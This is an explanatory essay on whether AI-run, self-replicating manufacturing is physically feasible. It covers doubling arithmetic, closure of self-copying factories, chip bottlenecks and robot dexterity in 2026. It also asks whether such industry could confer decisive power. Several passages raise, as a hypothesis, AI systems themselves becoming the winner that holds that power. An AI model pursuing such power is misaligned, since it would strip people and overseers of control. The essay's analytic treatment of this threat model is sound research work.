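# Exponential manufacturing: whether it is physically possible, and what it would mean for power between humans and advanced AI

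## The claim and its premises

Exponential manufacturing is production in which most of the output is more production capacity. For example, a plant makes machine tools, the tools equip a second plant, both plants make tools, and capacity grows by a constant factor in each unit of time. Factories today mostly make things for people to use, and a firm that wants another factory has to find people to staff it. The need for workers is central to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out that however cheap machines become, nobody can yet manufacture the workers to run them. Extra factories would stand idle, so societies consume most of what they make.

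Advanced AI might change that. If AI systems could do the mental work of production and control robots that do the manual work, then factories could make new workers, in the form of robots and computer chips, just as they make other machines. Expanding the workforce would no longer require waiting for children to grow up.

People connect this with power because industry and power have long been linked. Binder recalls that war planners paid for the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms. Governments have also needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given the people some leverage over them. An actor whose factories build factories without human help might outproduce every rival and depend on nobody. That actor might be a state, a company or, in the more alarming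 versions, the AI systems themselves.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Let *Y*₀ be output today and *g* the growth rate per year, compounding continuously. Output after *t* years is then

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ × e^(*g* × *t*)

and the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by *g*. A rich country in a good year grows at around 0.03, which gives a doubling time of 23 years. A rate of 0.693 gives one year exactly. At 0.8, roughly the figure that Binder computes for a fully automated United States in *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), output doubles in a little over ten months.

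| Doublings | Output multiplied by | Time at 3% a year | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 23 years | 1 year | 1 month |
| 5 | 32 | 116 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 231 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 462 years | 20 years | 20 months |

Each doubling adds as much capacity as already exists, so starting size and resource ceilings matter less than one might expect. An actor that begins with a tenth of its rival's machines and grows at the same rate trails by only 3.3 doublings, and a tenfold larger supply of a scarce material allows only 3.3 more. An early start, however, matters a great deal. If two actors grow at the same rate and one begins *h* years earlier, the leader's output is 2^(*h*/doubling time) times the follower's. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the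 production, as Binder notes. With growth of 3 per cent a year, the same head start gives it 6 per cent more. With monthly doubling, it would give the leader nearly 17 million times the production, if doubling could continue for that long.

Growth is exponential when output goes back into capacity and the new capacity is as productive as the old. Growth can be fast without meeting these conditions. If a factory makes a million robots a year and sells them all to households, the robots don't add to its capacity, and it keeps making a million a year. The stock of robots grows by 100 per cent in the second year but by only about 1 per cent in the hundredth. A country can also raise its output quickly by putting idle factories and workers to use, but it can do so only once.

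The growth rate itself can also rise. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a simple test for this, which is whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and this alone keeps the growth rate constant. If the robots also improve robot technology even slightly, output more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, ten doublings take six and a half years instead of ten, and infinitely many fit into a decade. No physical system can double infinitely many times, so this kind of growth must eventually end.

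Growth can also level off. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a proposal called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, until they cover both surfaces. For most of its course, this kind of growth looks just like unlimited growth. If there is room for a million arms, ten doublings from a single arm fill about a thousandth of the space, and an observer would see no significant slowing. Another ten doublings would fill the rest. Past doublings are therefore weak evidence of how many remain, and an observer can work that out only by knowing the limit.

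In the same proposal, doubling also depends on outside sources that do not double with the arms. The arms need parts made elsewhere by lithography (the technique that prints circuits on chips), as well as external power and control signals.

### Where the terms come from

The term "exponential manufacturing" goes back at least to "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper by Chris Phoenix and K. Eric Drexler in *Nanotechnology*. The Institute of Physics released it on 9 June 2004, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). The paper is about molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products using machines that place molecules at chosen positions. Phoenix and Drexler wrote it to answer the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.

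The paper that popularized the term was partly an argument against self-copying machines. A few days later, Drexler (2004) summarized its message in a press piece, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He also complained that the grey goo scare had distracted from more serious matters, including strategic competition. Mike Treder and Phoenix later used the term in a chapter title, "Challenges and Pitfalls of Exponential Manufacturing". In the chapter, as summarized in *Molecular Manufacturing*, an article published at Dartmouth College, the first tools able to position atoms would make better tools, which would in turn make still better ones. This growth comes from improving the tools as much as from adding more of them, so it is closer to accelerating growth than to plain doubling.

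"Industrial explosion" is a newer phrase and a narrower one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar gave it its present meaning in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), on the model of "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems able to design better AI systems would set off a rapid rise in capability. In the physical version, robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages:

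- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems plan the work and instruct human workers in real time, which makes those workers and their firms more productive.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines under AI control replace human manual labour and can make more of themselves.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of structures, and because small things are quicker to build, they multiply faster still.

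Manufacturing becomes exponential in the strict sense only in the second stage. In the first, people still do the physical work, so output can rise only until they work about as well as people can. Davidson and Hadshar treat the stages as a schema and consider none of them inevitable. They describe their text as a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its conclusions.

Davidson and Hadshar think it more plausible that self-replication will involve a whole array of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, which together can reproduce the array. Probably no single robot will build a copy of itself. This broadly fits Drexler's point of two decades earlier, since a system can enlarge its capacity without containing any machine that could run out of control on its own.

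### Seven premises

The claim that AI-driven manufacturing could decide who holds power is really several claims, which people often accept or reject as a lump. Spelled out, the argument needs seven premises:

1. AI can do the mental and manual work of production.
2. A production system without people can make all its own parts.
3. Such a system copies itself quickly.
4. Energy, raw materials and the removal of waste heat allow many doublings.
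5. Whoever starts first pulls away from the others.
6. Greater output becomes power.
7. The winner can be a small group or the AI systems themselves.

Physics and engineering determine whether machines can do the work, whether they can make every part they need, and whether the planet has room for many doublings. The speed of copying depends partly on physics, since concrete takes time to set and factories take time to build, and partly on economics, since the owners of the machines choose how much output to reinvest and how much to consume. Whether a leader can pull away from its rivals depends on both economics and strategy, because rivals can buy, imitate or steal what the leader has. Whether greater output brings power, and who ends up holding that power, are questions of strategy and politics.

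Separating the premises helps show which one people disagree about, which is often not the one they seem to be arguing about. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies in *The AI industrial explosion* that this forecast amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen. That prediction may be right, but it is a claim about technology, so on his account the economists are denying the first premise while seeming to argue about the third. This is fair to many of them, but it may overlook those who accept that machines could do all the work and still expect governments to forbid much of it.

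His own calculation is conditional in the same way. He assumes the first premise and works out what follows for the third. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and a reader who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems correct, because a growth rate calculated by assuming full automation is not evidence that full automation is coming.

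The strategic premises need the concept of a "decisive strategic advantage". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and he used this term for the lead it would need. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) reading guide to the chapter, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes this from a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A project might have the advantage and never use it to form a singleton.

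The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is high, and according to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, it depends on the agent's situation. A technology that would have brought world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough now. By the same reasoning, a fourfold lead in production might be decisive against a rival with no other means of defence but fall well short against one with nuclear weapons.

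The later premises can be false even if the earlier ones are true. One example is the premise that the first to start pulls away. In a guest note in Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technique still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually does best by selling or leasing what it has, because a technology is worth more the more widely its owner can deploy it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, so at one doubling a year, the rest of the world would have to make no progress for about 13 years.

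Output also does not always bring power. In the discussion under the guide, Christiano says that an economically dominant firm seems much more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Factories are large and immobile, and another party's army may be nearby. Christiano makes an exception for rapid and unexpected jumps in capability, which would leave others no time to react, so this premise also depends partly on the speed of copying.

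Grace points out that AI systems could together be far more capable than all of humanity without holding a decisive strategic advantage, because they need not form one strategic unit and different parties may control different copies. She thinks this is the usual outcome when a technology develops. There is also some reason to expect the industrial route to concentrate power less than other routes would. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a rapid rise in AI capability from better software alone would favour whoever owned the chips and algorithms, whereas one that ran through robots and chip factories would spread power more broadly across the industrial base and might heavily involve China and the Gulf states.

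The full claim requires all seven premises to hold. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all seven would hold 48 per cent of the time; at 80 per cent each, 21 per cent. These probabilities are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. But several worrying outcomes don't require all seven premises. For a large state to dominate the others by outbuilding them, the first six would have to hold, but not the seventh. Ordinary people could lose their hold on governments even if no country pulled ahead, if machines replaced them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers everywhere at once. And as the EA Forum entry notes, dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, so an actor with far too few factories to rule the world may still have more than enough to wreck it.

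## What a production system needs in order to copy itself

The second premise is that a production system without people can make all its own parts. The system that copies itself is the whole array of factories Davidson and Hadshar have in mind, along with the mines, smelters and power plants that supply it. A lathe makes shafts and screws, other machines combine these with castings, motors and wiring, and the network as a whole makes new lathes. For this reason, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) compare industry to an ecosystem in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. A species can reproduce only with a vast number of other species around it, and they do not all reproduce at the same time.

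### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann made the first serious attempt to work out how a machine could copy itself. As the roboticist Alex Ellery summarizes it, von Neumann's model has four components: a set of instructions, a mechanism that copies the instructions, a controller that turns them into physical steps, and a constructor that carries out the steps.

The division into four parts answers an old objection, which is that a machine that copies itself would need a description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this regress by using its instructions in two ways, so they never have to describe themselves. It first follows them to build a new machine. It then copies them, without interpreting them, onto a blank tape in the new machine and switches that machine on.

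*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes two versions of a machine that copies itself. In the informal version, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up, throws back the wrong ones and joins the right ones. In the other, the machine is a pattern on an infinite grid of squares. Each square can be in any of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. Von Neumann proved that a pattern on this grid can build any machine of a certain class, including itself. The proof refutes the belief that a machine can only make something simpler than itself.

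Neither version deals with physical supply. The sea contains exactly the finished parts that the machine needs, and on the grid a blank square becomes a working component when the right signal reaches it. Von Neumann knew that choosing complicated enough parts could make the problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. How much a self-copying machine has achieved therefore depends on what its makers supply.

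### Closure

Engineers use the word closure for the degree to which a system makes everything it needs to copy itself. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds:

- **Matter:** the system can extract, shape and assemble all the materials and parts it consists of.
- **Energy:** it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do this.
- **Information:** it can control every step.

Labour needs to be counted separately here. The world economy already makes all its own machines and power, but people work at every stage, and whether robots could replace them is a separate question. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) describes a factory that makes almost all its own parts and grows exponentially, but astronauts operate it, so their number has to grow too. If ten people ran the first factory and the crew grew in proportion, ten doublings would require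 10,240 people.

A closed system in this sense still takes in ore and sunlight, but it no longer depends on other producers. It must be able to make every kind of part (qualitative closure), make enough of each (quantitative closure), and make them fast enough (throughput closure). These terms come from Freitas and Gilbreath.

The list of parts might seem to have no end, because every part requires tools, which have parts of their own. Whether it ends depends on how many new kinds of part each existing kind brings in. If the average is *m*, a design that starts with *N* kinds of part ends up with

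*N* × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *m*)

provided that *m* is below 1. A thousand kinds become 2,000 if *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the list never closes. Existing industry shows that the list can close, since all the machines that make machines are themselves products of industry. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper from 2015, Ellery concludes that standard parts will be essential, because otherwise the list grows too fast.

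Suppose now that a system weighs 100 tons, could double every year, and makes 95 per cent of its own mass. Outside suppliers provide the other 5 per cent. The imports have to double with every copy:

| Doubling | Size before it (tons) | Imports needed at 95% closure (tons) | Imports needed at 99.5% closure (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5th | 1,600 | 80 | 8 |
| 10th | 51,200 | 2,560 | 256 |
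| 20th | 52,428,800 | 2,621,440 | 262,144 |

If the suppliers can deliver only 50 tons a year, the system can add at most 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 tons a year, however many machines it has. It reaches that limit in the fifth year and adds 1,000 tons every year from then on. After ten years it weighs 7,600 tons, instead of the 102,400 it would have reached by continued doubling. If the suppliers expand by 3 per cent a year, the system's long-run growth rate will also be 3 per cent. Raising closure from 95 to 99.5 per cent makes the limit ten times higher, and only full closure removes it.

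### The lunar factory of 1980

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself there. The initial factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tons. It would contain robots to dig soil and pave the ground, a chemical plant to separate the elements, workshops, assembly robots, a central computer and a roof of solar cells, all on a disc 120 metres across. It would produce its own weight in components in one working year. In the study's growth table, a working year corresponds to two calendar years, presumably because the solar cells would produce no power during the lunar nights.

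The group chose both headline numbers before doing the detailed design. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell within the range of earlier estimates, which were 15 to 107 tons for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tons for an interstellar probe. The subsystem estimates later totaled between 63 and 146 tons, so the figure is consistent with the design but was not derived from it. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle.

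The study's best-known closure figure, 90 to 96 per cent, came from earlier work on space factories that made products other than copies of themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent consisted of "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The group's own calculation was about chemical elements. Freitas and Zachary (1981) set out the method. For each element *n*, let *O* be its share of the factory's mass, *I* its share of lunar soil, and *E* the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they put at 0.93. To get enough of the element for one kilogram of factory, the plant must process

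*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

kilograms of soil. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a factory that is half aluminium needs about 8 kilograms of soil per kilogram for that element. The soil holds only 14 parts per million of copper, and if the factory is 1 per cent copper, it needs about 750. The scarcest element sets the total. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s, full closure takes 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. With the 18 elements of the lunar design, it takes 45. In every case, the first 90 per cent of closure takes between 2 and 14. The last tenth is so expensive that Freitas and Zachary think importing it may often make more sense.

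The study is much weaker on whether the seed could make the right parts than on whether it would have the right elements. A rigorous check would have listed every component in the seed and shown that the workshops could make each one in time. According to *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, this would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system, and the group did not attempt it. Instead, the group took a generic list of machine parts (bolts, shafts, gaskets, pipes) and argued that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser cutting could probably make them all. At an assumed 100 grams per part, the seed would have about a million parts, and its casting robot would have to prepare a mould every 30 seconds for a year.

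This argument is reasonable for bolts and shafts, but it does not extend to electronics, which are the hardest parts to make and the ones for which the study offers the least support. The appendix gives only an estimate of 7,000 kilograms for the chip-making equipment, taken from a personal communication.

### Machines that people have built, and newer designs

Physical demonstrations so far have relied on ready-made parts, as in von Neumann's sea of parts. Freitas and Zachary mention simple machines from the late 1950s that could replicate in highly specialised surroundings. One of these, by L. S. Penrose, was a set of shaped blocks that hooked together in the pattern of a starting pair when someone shook the tray. In 2005, researchers at Cornell University demonstrated a small tower of robotic cubes that built a second tower. People placed the cubes at fixed pick-up points, and each cube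 already contained a motor and processor.

RepRap printers, desktop 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts, go further on materials but less far on assembly. The owner buys the motors, electronics and metal fittings, and puts the copy together by hand. Project Dyson puts their closure at about 50 per cent, counting only structural parts, and says that no complex manufacturing system is known to have demonstrated more than 95 per cent. Project Dyson is an anonymous website about construction in space, so it is a weak source for both figures.

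Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc announced a factory in which robots would build robots, with about 100 people to supervise it. Such a plant automates one stage of production and still needs steel, chips and electricity from the rest of industry.

Metzger and colleagues propose working towards closure in stages. About 8 tons of equipment would land on the Moon first and build a second generation, which would be cruder and two and a half times as heavy because the first alloys would be poor. Over six generations, the industry would return to modern technology, making 90, then 95, then 99 and finally 100 per cent of its own electronics. Earth would send between 12 and 41 tons in total. When they ran the same model without local chip production, the mass of imported chips grew exponentially, as in the example above, and within a few decades the chips became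 too expensive to launch.

The result depends heavily on the model's inputs. The model assumes 3D printers several times faster than the commercial ones of the time, and robots that, after a few decades of progress, can build chip-making machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The second assumption may come true with full automation, but the model provides no evidence for it.

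Most designs since 2020 still import the parts that are difficult to make. In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), one rocket carries a seed package to an asteroid, where thousands of spider-like robots are built with frames of local material. Yordanov and Sotirov's lunar design, described in Space Settlement Progress' *Bridging the silicon gap for autonomous lunar manufacturing*, puts the imported processors and precision instruments in one protected central machine, so that the simpler machines around it can be made of local materials. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) instead starts with a list of materials obtainable on the Moon, works out the chemistry to purify them, and designs the major components for 3D printing from those materials alone. All of these designs exist only on paper.

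Nearly all the work on closure concerns space, where every imported kilogram is expensive. Engineers have had little reason to ask what a factory on Earth could do without suppliers, because it can order a missing part and have it within days, but the question becomes important when suppliers might refuse to sell to it.

### Advanced chips

Chips are the hardest case because the tools that make them are among the most difficult things to make. The finest circuits require lithography with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines for this, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Project Dyson's list of obstacles to making chips in space also includes the light sources, high-vacuum chambers, alignment optics, ultra-clean rooms and high-purity gases. A chip plant needs all of these, and most of the equipment contains chips.

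One reader of *The AI industrial explosion* commented that doubling the output of leading chips every year might well be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. The reader argued that the sector is very complex and has long lead times, so even a massive increase in spending might not speed it up enough. Binder (djbinder) replied that chip production is not a large fraction of the physical capital required, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that extra capacity can make up for long lead times.

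The arithmetic behind his reply is sound. Suppose that a chip-making machine takes two years from order to first use, in an economy that doubles every year. By the time the machine is ready, the economy will be four times as large, so the makers must start four machines for every one that today's economy needs. If chip-making used 2 per cent of all capital (an illustrative figure) and the delay quadrupled that amount, the economy's total need for capital would rise by only 6 per cent.

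But the reply assumes that someone can build more of every kind of plant, including the plants that make the lithography machines. A small share of capital means that expansion would be cheap for an economy that has the whole supply chain. It does not help an actor that lacks one part of it, just as the system in the earlier example could not make up for its missing 5 per cent by building more of the other 95.

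Binder's data are also too coarse to settle the matter. His tables track purchases among 398 sectors, but his capital figures cover only about 70 industries, so each sector is assigned its industry's average. A leading chip plant, despite its extremely expensive equipment, therefore counts as an average electronics producer. The main calculation uses American tables and leaves out trade, so the Dutch factory that assembles the lithography machines does not appear as a separate step. Using coarser data doesn't necessarily make growth look faster. With 45 sectors instead of 398, Binder's growth rate for the United States falls from 0.61 to 0.54 a year. But a sector average can't reveal a single irreplaceable supplier within the sector. Binder acknowledges that he has not investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck may be hidden within a larger sector.

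Binder's claim about the small share also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. He assumes that a server and its share of the data centre cost $425,000 and replace about 130 workers, or about $3,300 per worker. If AI systems needed a thousand times as much computing, the cost would be $3.3 million per worker, and chips would dominate the cost of the whole economy. He accepts that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the effect to be temporary because computing costs keep falling.

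A production system might get around the chip bottleneck by using older kinds of chips, which more firms can make and which don't require extreme ultraviolet light. Metzger and colleagues expect their lunar industry to start with such chips, and expect them to be adequate. A system that ran on them would need more silicon and electricity for the same computation, but it could much more easily make all its own parts. Probably the most useful number missing from this debate is how much more silicon and electricity it would need.

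### How small a closed system can be

The minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown in 1980, as Freitas and Gilbreath state, and later designs have not established it. The low end of the range is the lunar seed, which has the mass of a large aircraft and, by the study's own estimates, about ten times as many parts. No one has checked that the seed could make all of those parts. The high end is the world economy, the only system known to reproduce everything it uses, including advanced chips. Binder puts the capital of the United States at about $34 trillion, including roads and water systems, yet the country still buys its most advanced lithography machines abroad.

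A system designed for copying could surely be much smaller than that. Most of a modern economy serves consumers, and a system built for growth could drop those products, standardise its parts and avoid rare materials, as the lunar designers did when they cut the number of elements from 84 to 18. But equipment has minimum sizes, so the system could not shrink indefinitely. The limit for the lunar chemical plant was already about a ton, and a chip plant or a steelworks is far larger. Closure also adds weight. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes an estimate for a factory with 80 per cent closure, which would import a fifth of the mass of each copy, and notes that a fully closed factory would be heavier because it would need more kinds of process.

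Until someone works through a complete parts list, the sensible guess is that full closure on Earth takes something like the industrial base of a large state or an alliance, far more than a company or small group has. A small actor could still start with goods from the ordinary economy and reinvest everything it makes, like the autonomous sector Binder models in the second part of *The AI industrial explosion*. While it depends on those goods, its suppliers and the governments over them can cut it off.

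The owner of a system could try to stockpile what the system cannot make. For a system of mass *M* that imports a fraction *f* of each copy, the stock needed for *n* doublings is *f* × *M* × (2ⁿ − 1), ignoring wear. A 100-ton system that imports 5 per cent needs 5,115 tons for ten doublings, about 51 times its starting weight. If it imports only chips, and these make up a thousandth of its mass, it needs 102 tons. Ten further doublings would take another 105,000 tons, so the owner would need its own chip industry by then.

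## Whether machines can do the physical work

A factory that makes all its own parts still needs someone to carry them, fit them together and repair what breaks. The first premise is that AI could take over this manual work as well as the mental work. So far it has progressed faster at the mental work. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but in early 2026 no robot could assemble flat-pack furniture.

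### The argument from remote control

Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also control a suitable robot. In his view, it would already have the necessary skills, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, real-time control and predicting how objects move.

He thinks suitable machines have existed for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines did skilled work when a person did the seeing and thinking remotely. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote control for underwater construction and surgery. Simple hands can do skilled work too. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook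 prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch.

The first step of this argument is nearly true by definition. Driving a submersible's arm from a ship is a remote job, so an AI that can do *every* remote job can do that one. But an AI might do nearly all remote jobs and still fail at this one, because whoever controls the arm has a fraction of a second to react when a bolt slips, while an engineer has minutes to decide where the bolt should go. Forethought expects AI to be able to do physical tasks later than mental ones, partly because physical tasks are more varied and partly because data on them is expensive to gather.

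The history of remote control is better evidence because it tests the hardware separately from the control. Machines could do some skilled tasks when a competent person controlled them. But as Binder says, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than working by hand. This history therefore can't show that machine hands would work as fast as human ones or last through years of factory shifts.

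### Touch and dexterity

The best-known case against the humanoid companies is *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) by Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Brooks argues that the American companies Tesla and Figure are training their humanoids on the wrong data. Both rely on videos of people doing tasks, which don't record touch.

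Human hands depend heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks accepts that machine learning has mastered speech, images and text, but engineers first put that data into a form that suited human perception. They could also draw on a long tradition of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing, while no such tradition exists for touch.

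Brooks also disputes that the hardware is ready. He writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s remains the standard robot hand. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Brooks thinks investors in humanoids are wasting their money.

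The match demonstration does not fully support Brooks's argument. The woman did light the match, so losing touch slowed her down but did not make the task impossible, though she had learned the task with touch and could still feel with the rest of her hand. When a reader suggested that slow robots could compensate by working all day, Brooks replied that he was not arguing about speed, and that current methods would never learn the tasks at all. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds a job. Brooks answered that she could not do what many factory workers do constantly, such as reaching into a space they can't see and picking out the right object by feel.

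That answer is fair as long as the job stays the same, but an automated factory could put every part where a camera can see it. Binder similarly argues that production demands dexterity because people designed it around hands, and that a robot's tools could be mounted directly on its arm. Brooks might well agree, since he is criticizing the idea that humanoids can step into human jobs without any redesign. He expects the "humanoids" of fifteen years from now to have wheels, grippers, suction cups and extra sensors. His warning that full-sized walking robots are dangerous when they fall also matters less in a factory with no people in it. If he is right, Tesla and Figure have a serious problem, but the first premise could still be true.

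Robots have also done better than Brooks expected on some of his own examples. He pointed to fifteen challenge tasks proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, which an eight-year-old could do but which Holson chose to be difficult for existing methods. Holson explained in IEEE Spectrum that making a peanut butter sandwich requires a firm grip on the knife, which is very hard for robot grippers. About three months later, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that its robots had completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and the second-hardest in the other two. Most tasks took under nine hours of new training data each.

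Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting he was wrong to think the tasks needed force sensing or many-fingered hands, since cameras and pincer grippers were enough.

The average success rate was only 52 per cent, far below what a factory needs, even though the company trained the robots for each task separately. Encouragingly, general experience of handling objects seems to carry over to new tasks, since a model given the same new data but not the company's earlier training on many kinds of robot task never succeeded. Physical Intelligence concludes that manual skill has lagged behind because of missing data, since people fill the web with text but rarely describe how to move an arm. If so, the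 gap should shrink as more robots go to work and record what they do. The supply of touch data may improve as well. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new robot hand with touch sensing over its whole surface. It comes from a spin-off of the Chinese firm AgiBot, and the spin-off has made 15,000 hands of various kinds.

### What robots could do in 2026

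*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published in February by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most careful survey. It leaves out robots that follow a script or a human operator, which are most of the industrial robots now in use. The table shows its findings on handling objects, along with the challenge tasks.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Setting |
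|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods (Amazon and others) | over 99%, according to roboticists | close to human | working warehouses |
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | 99%, company claim | human, company claim | working factory |
| Folding napkins (DYNA) | 99.4% | about 60% | 24-hour run |
| Sorting parcels (Figure) | 95%, company claim | about a quarter | one-hour demonstration |
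| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | about a fifth | laboratory |
| Challenge tasks (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | about a fifth for using a key | demonstrations |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture (Berkeley) | never completed | – | laboratory |

Some of these figures look generous. DYNA's robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one about every 100 seconds. If that is 60 per cent of human speed, a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin, which seems too slow.

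Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, and suggest that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day. This works only for the faster robots. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of a person's work, which is nearly a full shift, while one working at a tenth of human speed does only two hours' worth.

Reliability matters more in jobs with many steps. If assembling a machine takes 100 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of the machines will be assembled correctly. At 99.9 per cent per step, 90 per cent will. Robots can correct some of their own mistakes, as Figure's did, so the errors that matter are those that need a person. By that measure, DYNA's 24-hour run may be the most impressive result in the survey, because nobody had to intervene.

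Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with objects and places that the robot has not trained on. The owners of a warehouse or factory can partly avoid the problem by designing the surroundings to suit the robot and keeping them the same. A building site changes every day, and an economy that keeps doubling would be full of building sites. Some of the work there is already feasible, and thousands of self-driving trucks haul ore in mines. But construction robots mostly do single steps, such as bricklaying, and the Berkeley furniture robot could only position one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. Robots in early 2026 were thus weakest at fitting varied parts together and working in changing surroundings, both of which are a large part of building a new factory.

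### How many robots there are, and what they cost

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, so almost a third of the new robots must have replaced old ones. At 9 per cent a year, the stock doubles in eight years. The most recent doubling Davidson and Hadshar (2025) found took six years. China's stock doubled faster, from 1 million robots in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to IFR data reported by China Daily (2025).

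Humanoids are a tiny addition to this, but their numbers are growing very quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports one research firm's estimate that 19,100 were shipped in the first half of 2026 and Counterpoint's estimate of more than 22,000. It also reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint's figure is almost four times that of a year earlier. Its count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

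Few of these robots do factory work. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and many customers of Unitree, the second-largest maker, buy its robots for research or entertainment. Counterpoint describes the use of humanoids in manufacturing and warehouses as still at the proof-of-concept stage. UBTech, the third-largest maker, has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model to 5,000 units. Chinese makers shipped over 97 per cent of all humanoids in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Tesla, Figure and every other maker outside China therefore shipped several hundred at most between them.

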